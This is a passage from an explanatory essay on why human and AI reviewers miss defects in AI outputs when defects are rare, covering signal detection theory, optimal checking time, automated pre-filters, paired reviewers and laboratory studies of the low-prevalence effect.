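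The reviewer may also weigh errors differently from the organisation, although Meyer and Kuchar assume that the two agree. An engineer who has to argue with a colleague after every false alarm may feel that a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, when the organisation considers it 20 times as bad. At a prevalence of 1%, the best hit rate is 17% under the engineer's costs and 58% under the organisation's. An engineer who accepts the organisation's costs but thinks the prevalence is 0.1% will also catch only 17% of defects, because underestimating prevalence by a factor of ten has almost the same effect as underestimating the relative cost of a miss by a factor of ten. In both cases the engineer is reasoning correctly from a bad premise, and telling them to concentrate harder would not help.

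### Why most flags are wrong

In the example with 20-to-1 costs, only about 6 of the 41 flagged outputs are defective. The share of flags that are correct is called precision, or positive predictive value in medicine, and here it is 14%.

The odds that a flagged output is defective equal the ratio of defective to sound outputs multiplied by H/F, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 1%, the first ratio is 1 to 99, so half the flags can be correct only if the hit rate is 99 times the false-alarm rate. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 can achieve that only by being so strict that they catch about 18% of defects. Automatic alarms have the same problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers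 of conflicts between aircraft.

If the 20-to-1 costs are right, it would be a mistake to ask the reviewer for fewer flags, as a manager may well do on seeing that six in seven are wrong. Even the least suspicious outputs the reviewer flags are worth flagging, though they have only a 4.8% chance of being defective.

But the consequences of hits and false alarms may not stay fixed. Wickens and Colcombe describe a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm that is often false. If developers come to treat a reviewer's flags the same way, each false alarm also makes later hits less valuable, and the reviewer should require stronger evidence before flagging an output than the formula suggests.

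### How long to look

So far the reviewer has taken in all the evidence and only had to decide what to do about it. In practice the reviewer also decides how long to look, and looking takes time.

The standard theory of search comes from Bernard Koopman, who wrote up his work for the US Navy in 1946 and published a revised version in *The Theory of Search* (1957). Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the chance that a ship wandering at random over an area will find a stationary object. The derivation divides the ship's path into many short segments, each with the same small, independent chance of finding the object. The chance of not having found it yet then decays exponentially with the length of the path, but never reaches zero because the ship may keep crossing water it has already searched.

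Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this law to a person checking an AI's draft. If the draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within t minutes is

s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. A defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs E minutes to deal with later, and E is larger than R. A fraction p of drafts are defective, so the expected total time for checking, repair and later trouble is

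t + p × [s(t) × R + (1 − s(t)) × E]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. The probability that the draft has a defect that the reviewer has not found after t minutes is p × e^(−t/κ). One more minute finds such a defect with a probability of about 1/κ and saves E − R minutes if it does. So the reviewer should stop when p × e^(−t/κ) has fallen to

p† = κ/(E − R)

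and the best checking time is

t* = κ × ln(p/p†)

If p is below p† to begin with, the best checking time is zero.

The formula for p† does not include the prevalence of defects in the AI's drafts, so as long as checking is worthwhile, the reviewer stops at the same rate of escaped defects however good the AI is. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and E is 600 minutes, so p† is about 0.85%. The table shows what the best reviewer does at various prevalences.

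| Share of drafts that are defective | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Escaped defects per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

Reducing the AI's error rate from 30% to 2% saves more than 13 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't make the finished work more reliable. Quality improves only when the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. By contrast, making drafts easier to check lowers κ, so it also reduces the number of escaped defects.

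The share of defects caught falls from 97% to 15% even though the reviewer's skill and criterion haven't changed. Stopping early is a second way for a sensible reviewer to miss more defects when they are rare. It would be hard to distinguish from lapses of attention in the data, because a reviewer who stops early for good reasons also leaves material unread and misses even blatant defects in it.

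The result also requires the reviewer to know the prevalence. Lijo calculates that a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold, but still does some checking, spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, lets through ten times as many defects and loses 33.5 minutes overall once the later trouble is counted. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Trusting an AI too little is therefore much safer than trusting it too much, at least with the times assumed here. Establishing that no checking is needed is also laborious, because being 95% confident that prevalence is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts and finding no defects.

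### When the search result fails

Lijo states five assumptions: a draft has at most one defect that matters, detection follows the exponential law, repaired drafts are sound, the reviewer minimises expected time using a correct belief about defect prevalence, and the reviewer commits to a checking time in advance. The model also has no false alarms.

Committing in advance matters least. If the reviewer stops as soon as they find a defect, the best escape rate is 0.84% at a prevalence of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, so a better AI leads to slightly more escaped defects.

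The exponential law is more doubtful. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others. One problem in applying it to AI review is that some defects are harder to find than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which has a related model of checking, describes early checking as catching conspicuous errors and deeper checking as recomputing results or consulting an expert.

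Suppose half of the defects take an average of 1 minute to find and the other half take 20, with the same repair and escape costs as before. At a prevalence of 10%, the best reviewer checks for about 8 minutes and lets defects through in 3.4% of drafts. At 2%, the reviewer checks for about 2 minutes and lets defects through in 1.0% of drafts. In this case, a better AI improves the finished work even though the reviewer is still checking. So the claim that better AI makes the work faster without improving its quality depends heavily on all defects being about equally hard to find.

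A reviewer who searches systematically, for example by comparing every figure in a report with its source in order, never covers the same ground twice and eventually finishes. If each comparison is certain to reveal any error in that figure, every minute of checking is equally valuable until the end, so the reviewer should check either everything or nothing. As the AI improves, the reviewer catches every defect until prevalence falls so low that a full check is no longer worthwhile. The reviewer then stops checking and every defect escapes, so a slightly better AI can lead to worse finished work.

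Industrial engineers had already studied this trade-off in factory inspection. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balanced the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. Its sequel, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995), did the same for systematic search and treated the two strategies as lower and upper bounds on how well real inspectors perform. In Drury and Chi (1995), *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, ten students inspected circuit boards for faults. They searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, the best policy under the economic model, rather than after a time that varied smoothly with the fault rate.

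Lijo found all-or-nothing checking in an experiment with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up each of nine figures in a short financial brief. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When told truthfully that 2% did, it checked nothing in three quarters of cases. At 5% it checked every figure about half the time, and from 10% upwards it always did. Full checks caught every planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were defective and the true rate was 30%, errors remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. This supports the prediction about misplaced trust, but people, unlike this reviewer, are seldom given explicit values for checking time and missed errors.

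A fuller account would include both searching for suspicious material and deciding whether to flag it. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* combined the two in one model and found that their best settings were independent. If that holds for AI outputs, an organisation can work out the best criterion and the best checking time separately.

### Putting an automated filter first

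An organisation can also change the prevalence that the reviewer faces. Suppose an automated filter, such as a set of tests or another AI, flags 90% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are defective, the filter sorts them as follows.

| | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Filter passes | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

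The reviewer should set a separate criterion for each pile, using the formula for β* with the prevalence in that pile in place of p. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should catch 90% of the defects in the pile that the filter flagged and flag 24% of the sound outputs there. In the other pile, the reviewer should catch 18% of the defects and flag 0.2% of the sound outputs.

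The overall hit rate is the average of the rates for the two piles, weighted by each pile's share of the defects, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out. The filter raises this rate from 58% to 83% and lowers the overall false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 2.6%. The total cost per 1,000 outputs drops from 120 to 59. Almost all of this gain comes from the flagged pile. If the reviewer reads only the 108 outputs per 1,000 that the filter flags and lets the rest through, the cost is 61.

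Pollack and Madans first studied the joint performance of people and automation in 1964, according to Wickens and Colcombe. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed it in detail, with cockpits, power plants and automated factories in mind. They treated the person and the automatic alarm as two detectors monitoring partially correlated, noisy channels. Designers usually set the alarm to perform as well as possible by itself, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the person and the alarm together.

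If nobody checked its flags, the filter in the example would do best by flagging only 2.8% of sound outputs and 74% of defective ones. Its loss would then be 79 per 1,000 outputs, against 119 at its actual, looser setting. But if a reviewer reads everything the filter flags, the looser setting is better, with a loss of 61 against 68 for the stricter one, because the reviewer can clear the extra false alarms but cannot recover a defect that the filter passed.

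The reviewer also has to read three times as many outputs at the looser setting. If the burden of reading one output is more than about a tenth of the burden of a false alarm, the stricter setting becomes the better choice. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended setting the alarm with the operator's workload in mind.

Wickens and Colcombe summarise Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Their own experiments with student pilots supported tolerating more false alarms, because an alarm that produced four false alarms for every miss still improved accuracy. But more than half of the events in those experiments were real conflicts, so false alarms made up a much smaller share of all alarms than they would at a prevalence of 1%.

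These calculations optimistically assume that the filter's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, both among sound outputs and among defective ones. Sound code that the filter wrongly flags probably looks odd, so the reviewer will tend to wrongly flag it too, and a defect subtle enough to pass the filter is probably harder for a person to spot.

Even with unrelated errors, the benefit can be small. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible sensitivity for a person aided by a filter that gives only a yes or a no. If both have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. A person with a d′ of 1 and a filter with a d′ of 2 can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. For other values, a good approximation is

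d′ combined = √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂)

where d′₁ and d′₂ are the two separate sensitivities. People may well fall short of this. In the quality-control task, participants with a d′ of 1 could use a classifier with a d′ of 2.3, and their combined d′ was only 2.0. They would have done better to copy the classifier every time.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most if their errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Suppose two such reviewers each catch 58% of defects and flag 3.6% of sound outputs, and an output counts as flagged if either of them flags it. Both miss a defect 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18%, of the time, so the pair catches 82% of defects, but it also flags 7.1% of sound outputs.

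*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this rule "believe the positive". Under the opposite rule, "believe the negative", an output counts as flagged only if both reviewers flag it. This lowers the pair's false-alarm rate to 0.13%, but also lowers its hit rate to 34%.

False alarms also rise under "believe the positive", so part of the improvement comes only from the pair's looser criterion. The rest is a gain in sensitivity. If both reviewers become a little stricter, so that each catches 46% of defects and flags 1.8% of sound outputs, together they catch 71% and flag 3.6%. That is 13 percentage points more defects than one reviewer catches at about the same false-alarm rate. Pooling their degrees of suspicion instead of their votes would be better still. Their combined d′ would be up to √(2² + 2²), or 2.83, and they could catch about 85% of defects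 at that false-alarm rate.

Correlated errors reduce both effects. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* expresses the combined rates in terms of the correlation between two tests' results, calculated separately for people with and without the disease. For two reviewers with the same hit rate H and a correlation r between their flags on defective outputs, the chance that both miss a defect is

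(1 − H)² + r × H × (1 − H)

The same formula with F in place of H gives the chance that neither reviewer flags a sound output. If r is 0.5 in both cases, the pair from the example catches 70% of defects instead of 82%, and flags 5.3% of sound outputs instead of 7.1%. If r is 1, adding the second reviewer changes neither rate.

Radiologists' errors seem to be far from independent. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* simulated pairs of mammogram readers from real readings in three countries, counting a scan as flagged if either reader flagged it. In Sweden, single readers had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Every way of pairing readers raised both rates, to at least 65% and 4.5%. If two readers with the single-reader rates made errors independently, their combined rates would have been 84% and 6.9%.

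AI reviewers share blind spots too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that if one AI writes code and another from the same family reviews it, they will miss much the same defects, so the chance that both miss a defect is close to the chance that either one alone misses it. Measured correlations are lower. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewing systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 in which errors they caught. At those correlations, two reviewers who each catch 58% of defects would together catch 69% to 77%. Even so, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined findings of several AI reviewers matched only 56.7% of planted errors.

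The order of review also matters, because a reviewer who sees only what a colleague has approved faces a lower defect prevalence, as does one who sees only what a filter has passed. In the 20-to-1 example, after the first reviewer removes about 6 of the 10 defects, 0.44% of the approved outputs are defective. The second reviewer's best hit rate is then about 41%, although both reviewers are equally skilled.

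The result is more extreme in the search model. The first reviewer stops when more checking is no longer worth the time, which leaves the share of defective drafts at exactly p†. If a second reviewer finds the remaining defects no faster and weighs time against missed defects in the same way, the second reviewer's best checking time is zero.

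## Laboratory experiments with rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, as a well-calibrated reviewer would. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly through visual search, in which a person looks through a display for a particular object and answers "present" or "absent". The object corresponds to the defect, and answering "present" corresponds to flagging.

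### The founding experiments

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent greyscale photographs of objects on a noisy background. The researchers varied how often a picture contained a tool.

| Prevalence | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

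If d′ stayed constant, these figures imply under the equal-variance model that the criterion rose by 0.48 as prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and by another 0.47 as it fell from 10% to 1%. The natural logarithm of the odds against a target also rose by two similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.4, and the best criterion rises linearly with that logarithm. People therefore adjusted to rarity in about the right pattern, though not necessarily by the right amount. If the pattern continued, they would miss nearly half of the tools at a prevalence of 0.1%.

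Data from a smartphone game suggest that misses keep rising as targets become rarer. In *Airport Scanner*, players screen luggage for 78 prohibited items, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* and found a logarithmic relationship between detection and frequency. The items also looked different from one another, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that the frequency of each kind of defect matters, as well as the frequency of defects overall. For example, an AI system may often write clumsy code but very rarely write code that leaks passwords.

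The 2005 experiment could not establish whether people had become stricter or less sensitive, because they raised false alarms on only 0.03% of pictures without a tool, a rate too low to show a decrease. In 2007 Wolfe and a larger group instead had people search simulated X-rays of baggage for guns and knives. According to the summary in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), misses rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people adopted a stricter criterion. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) reports that people in experiments of this kind can miss 30–40% of targets that appear on 1–2% of trials.

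### Two thresholds

People also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" both varied with prevalence, while sensitivity and the time people took to find a target did not. They concluded that prevalence affects two separate thresholds.

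A person searching for a target uses two thresholds. The first is the amount of evidence they need before calling an item a target. The second, the quitting threshold, determines how long they search before answering "absent". In code review, the first would be how odd a line has to look before the engineer calls it a bug, and the second how much of an apparently clean change the engineer reads before approving it. A well-calibrated reviewer would adjust both when defects become rare.

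Eye tracking can separate giving up early from demanding too much evidence, because a person who gives up early never looks at the target, while a person who demands too much evidence looks at it and rejects it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite their earlier study at 10% prevalence, in which people never looked at the target in 76% of misses. Telling people to flag anything suspicious would do little to prevent those misses.

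Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). Somebody who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again out of habit and realise the mistake a moment later. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. In later experiments, however, people still missed many rare targets of some kinds even when they could correct themselves, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that such slips have not worked as a general explanation. They probably matter even less in code review, where approving a change usually takes longer than pressing a key.

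### Does rarity lower sensitivity?

The best evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026). They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, with tasks ranging from finding a T among Ls to reading medical images. Each compared a medium target prevalence of 40–60% with a low one of 1–30%, usually 2–5%.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation among people. They subtracted the low-prevalence result from the medium-prevalence one. A negative g for the criterion therefore means people were stricter when targets were rare, and a positive g for sensitivity means they were less sensitive in that condition.

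| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The criterion shift (g = 1.80) is very large by the standards of psychology. But g measures the shift relative to how much people differ, not in units of c. If people's criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, c would have risen by 0.54. The average difference in sensitivity was small and could easily be due to chance. Horowitz had reached the same conclusions in a 2017 meta-analysis of 37 comparisons from 13 publications.

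In visual search, people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to say "present". Caruso and colleagues found no sign that this differed between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. There is little support for the claim that rarity generally makes people less able to tell targets from non-targets.

A small loss of sensitivity remains possible. If people's d′ values had a standard deviation of 0.6, the top of the confidence interval would correspond to a loss of about 0.22 in d′. That would lower the hit rate of a reviewer with a d′ of 2 from 64% to 55% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some individual experiments found losses of about this size. In one of Lyu and colleagues' conditions, d′ fell from 2.59 to 2.33 when prevalence dropped from 50% to 10%.

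Unequal variances, like those that the baggage screeners' confidence ratings suggested, could also hide a loss of sensitivity, because they raise the usual d′ when a person becomes stricter. Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 64% to 44% and their false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.6%. The usual d′ stays at 2, but with a slope of 0.5, d_a, which allows for unequal variances, falls from about 1.5 to 1.2. The meta-analysis used the usual d′, so it can't rule out such a loss.

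The average criterion shift also seems too large. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a likelier explanation, since the results varied a lot for other reasons too. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications did not report enough data. It would take many missing null results to bring the average of −1.80 to zero, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size.

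Caruso and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that made the shift larger. They found that it was larger when the two prevalences were further apart and when participants received feedback after every trial. Such feedback increased the shift by 0.97. This evidence is weaker than the main result because they ran 24 such tests and could expect about one to reach significance by chance. The result for feedback was also not far below the usual threshold (p = 0.034). Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no clear difference, but all six estimates for it came from a single publication. Experiments that varied feedback directly provide better evidence about its effect.

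### When people become less strict

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, which they called prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people dots one at a time, in colours that ranged from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. Over the experiment the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they had previously called purple. Their judgments shifted in the same way when threatening faces or unethical proposals for experiments became rare.

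Their participants never learned whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, tested whether this explained the difference. They had people judge 600 dots with feedback after each one and another 600 without, and analysed data from 51 of them. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped without warning from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue dots were rare, people became less likely to call a dot of a given colour blue if they received feedback, and more likely if they did not. Sensitivity hardly changed, so the shift in both conditions was in the criterion.

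Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people monitor. Without feedback, people can track only their own answers. They notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start saying it more readily. With feedback, they can see their errors, and when blue dots are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so they become stricter.

In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, and the results depended on whether they began with or without feedback. People who began without feedback broadened their idea of the rounded shape when it became rare. Those who began with feedback did not do so when they later worked without it, and seem to have kept the strict criterion they had just learned. Some people in the feedback conditions also missed unambiguous shapes and colours, which a modest change of criterion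 cannot easily explain. They were answering slightly faster by then, so haste may partly explain these misses.

The reversal is less common in more realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on hazards in road scenes and on cancerous blood cells. The low-prevalence effect appeared with feedback and disappeared without it, but people did not reliably adopt a looser criterion. The blood-cell result held for both experts and novices. Lyu and colleagues report the same pattern in fingerprint examiners.

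In searches through cluttered displays, the prevalence effect persists without feedback. The meta-analysis found an average shift of −1.80, with an extra 0.97 in magnitude when studies gave feedback after each trial. If every study had given feedback, these figures would imply a shift of about −0.83 without it. Some studies gave none, so the implied shift without feedback is larger in magnitude than that.

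Most review of AI outputs resembles the experiments without feedback, because reviewers seldom learn promptly whether they were right. How rarity affects reviewers probably depends on the kind of defect. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is rude is much like deciding whether a face is threatening. As rude replies become rarer, a reviewer might start to flag replies that are merely brusque, and the organisation might wrongly conclude that the AI had stopped improving. Finding a wrong figure in a long report is more like visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without feedback.

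Reviewers often get lopsided feedback. A developer whose sound code gets flagged will probably object the same day, while a missed bug may come to light months later or never. The reviewer then learns about false alarms but not misses, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before flagging code. None of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback.

### Mind wandering

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They suggest that people get bored and stop paying attention when they search display after display without finding anything.

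In one experiment, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T of a particular colour among Ls, without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the difference was greater in the low-prevalence group. That group's minds also wandered more often in displays with a target. The best statistical model Dewis and colleagues compared for these displays predicted accuracy from mind wandering alone, and adding prevalence did not improve it.

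This supports the title less strongly than it seems to. In the winning model, prevalence affects neither accuracy nor mind wandering, so the model does not explain the low-prevalence effect that was clearly present in the full data. Its lead over the three next-best models was also within about two standard errors on one of the two measures used to compare them. In the model that included everything, low prevalence still reduced accuracy directly. The comparison relied on only about 35 displays per person in the low-prevalence group, because only those both contained a target and led to a question about mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than the title, that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it.

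They did not report d′, but we can calculate how it would change if inattention alone explained the rise in misses. Suppose that people at first miss 7% of targets and raise false alarms on 3% of the other displays. For lapses alone to raise misses to 30%, people would have to pass about a quarter of displays without examining them. False alarms would then fall to 2.3%, and measured d′ would drop from about 3.4 to 2.5. A drop that large would fit within the meta-analysis's confidence interval only if d′ varied among people with a standard deviation of more than 2, which is implausible.

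Mind wandering also does not easily explain how rare targets affect false alarms. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people raised more false alarms when their minds wandered, but fewer when targets were rare. If rarity affected false alarms only by making minds wander, they should have increased or stayed the same. A stricter criterion for reporting a target explains why they decreased.

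Mind wandering could still play a smaller role while average d′ stays stable, especially if unequal variances raise the measured value while lapses lower it. Its role may also be greater in real work than in the laboratory. Dewis and colleagues point out that being asked about mind wandering every few displays probably keeps people on task, and that even people whose minds had wandered often spotted the T. For a distracted reviewer, a subtle flaw in a legal argument is much harder to notice than a T.

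### Searches that nobody can end early

In 2024, Becker and colleagues tested the quitting-threshold explanation by removing the opportunity to quit. In one version of the task, 24 letters drifted continuously across the screen for 24 minutes, and people pressed a key whenever they saw the target. This version had no separate displays and no "absent" key. Other people searched ordinary still displays, which stayed on the screen for six seconds regardless of which key they pressed. If early quitting causes most of the misses, target rarity should have increased misses much less with the moving letters.

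Lower prevalence reduced detection by a similar amount in still and moving displays. Across both, people found 48.4% of targets at a prevalence of 40% and 43.5% at a prevalence of 10%. In a second experiment, each person looked for a T and an L at once. One letter appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, so half of all displays contained a target. People found 41.4% of the more common targets and 36.8% of the rarer ones. A general reluctance to keep searching can't explain this difference, because every search was for both letters.

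Becker and colleagues favour an activation-threshold explanation. On this view, the visual system gives every item a rough score, which is higher for items that are conspicuous or resemble the target. Only items that score above the threshold get a closer look. When a target is rare, fewer items qualify, even though the person never decides to stop searching.

A higher threshold could leave d′ unchanged. If it screens out both targets and the non-targets that resemble them, it works much like a stricter criterion applied earlier. If it mainly screens out targets, sensitivity should fall. The experiment does not show which is right. Hits fell by only about five points and false alarms did not change detectably, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. But a stricter criterion that lowered hits by that much would have lowered false alarms in the moving display only from about 1.6% to 1.2%, a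 change that could easily have gone undetected.

Early quitting may still matter where people can quit. In the still displays, people answered "absent" after 3.9 seconds when targets were rare and 4.2 seconds when they were more common. But the moving displays show that making reviewers spend a fixed time on each output would probably not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) also found that people often missed rare hazards in road scenes that they saw only briefly and could not choose to view for longer.

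### Remedies tried in the laboratory

Most attempts to reduce the effect of rarity have failed. Researchers have made people wait before answering, filmed them while they searched, split each display into two halves shown one after the other, and used live eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods reduced the effect, although filming improved detection overall.

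Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. People then found rare targets as reliably as common ones, but they also picked an item from every display that had no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect returned. A code reviewer who marks the most suspicious line in every change would presumably face the same problem when deciding which marked lines to flag.

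#### Bursts and probes

In a 2007 study, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies. Peltier and Becker report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that only one helped people find rare targets. It interrupted the low-prevalence search, which had no feedback, with short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as would be expected if they loosened the criterion.

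Becker and colleagues (2026) compared such a burst with single "probe" trials scattered through the work. Each of 102 students searched for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another block, they did the same with 50 extra trials that included feedback. About half of the students got these extra trials as a single burst in the middle, while the rest got them as scattered probes that always contained a T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays by about the same amount.

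The next experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to other targets. The researchers had 160 people look for both a T and an O, and varied how many probes contained each letter. Detection of a letter improved more when it appeared in more of the probes, and did not improve when it never appeared in them.

Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 people, suggested that this was because the probes changed where people looked more than how long they searched or how strictly they judged items. One of the two targets appeared in four fifths of the probes and the other in one fifth. Probes raised the overall hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share that they looked at and rejected did not change significantly. People did not inspect more items before answering "absent", but early in each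 search they looked more at items that resembled the frequently probed target.

Becker and colleagues conclude that probes improve sensitivity, since hits rose and false alarms did not. This conclusion is less certain than the gain in hits, because false alarms were so rare that an increase would be hard to detect. If the false-alarm rate in the third experiment started at 0.5%, a looser criterion that produced the same gain in hits would have raised it only to about 0.9%, or one extra false alarm for every two participants. The eye tracking is better evidence that something other than the criterion changed.

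A fourth experiment suggested that probes work by making targets seem more common, not just through feedback. If so, probes must look like real targets. Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, but CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that it may not yet be possible to make these images realistic enough to raise the perceived prevalence. For AI review, the narrow benefit may be a bigger worry. Planting off-by-one errors in code could make engineers better at noticing those errors but no better at detecting security holes.

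#### Probes or a second searcher?

The evidence for adding a second searcher is mixed. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that having two people work on the same search did not reduce the effect, while Kunar and colleagues found in 2021 that double reading did reduce misses. Two people who both expect few targets will tend to be strict about what they call a target and to stop early, so they are likely to miss many of the same ones.

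Probes also add much less work than a second searcher. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, probes added 50 trials to 250, or 20% more work, whereas a second searcher adds 100%. However, a second searcher might catch a kind of defect that nobody thought of planting. The two methods are therefore not close substitutes, and these experiments did not compare them directly.

#### False feedback and reward

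Because feedback affects the criterion, researchers have also tried giving false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. People then found more of the rare targets but raised more false alarms. In a study of mammograms by Kunar and colleagues in 2025, exaggerated reports of misses at the end of each block loosened people's criterion so much that the usual prevalence effect reversed. Lyu and colleagues doubt that false feedback is practical, because it raises ethical problems and people are unlikely to keep believing feedback they know is unreliable.

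*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when reward favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect. This only partly fits signal detection theory, under which a large enough reward should offset any degree of rarity.

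### From pictures to code and text

Visual search experiments isolate the effect of rarity well because the experimenter can show the same kind of display at every prevalence and always knows the right answer. Neither is true of ordinary work with AI outputs. When an AI system improves, its remaining defects are rarer but often subtler too, and either change could lower the hit rate. The experiments show that rarity alone is enough to lower the hit rate, in professionals as well as students.

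These experiments are less useful for predicting how far detection will fall. Most of them compare a low prevalence with one of about 50%, which few reviewers of AI outputs will ever face. A manager is more likely to want to know what happens when the share of defective outputs drops from 5% to 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the gap in percentage points, which would make the effect of a four-point drop almost negligible. In the 2005 experiment, however, misses rose more between 10% and 1% prevalence than between 50% and 10%. The gaps in the meta-analysis were all between 25 and 48 points, so its linear relationship is a poor guide to differences among very low prevalences.

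An engineer also has to watch for kinds of mistakes they have never seen, whereas someone looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like, and a search for guns and knives is only a little more open-ended. If expectations guide attention as narrowly as the probe experiments suggest, low prevalence could reduce detection of unfamiliar defects more than it reduces detection of letters on a screen, though these experiments did not test that.

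Some defects have no location in the output. A summary may omit the one clause in a contract that matters, or a program may lack a check that it needs. Other defects lie in the relation between two passages, each of which is fine by itself. The distinction between never looking at a target and looking at it without recognising it doesn't apply to these defects, because a reviewer can look at every word and still not make the comparison needed to find them.

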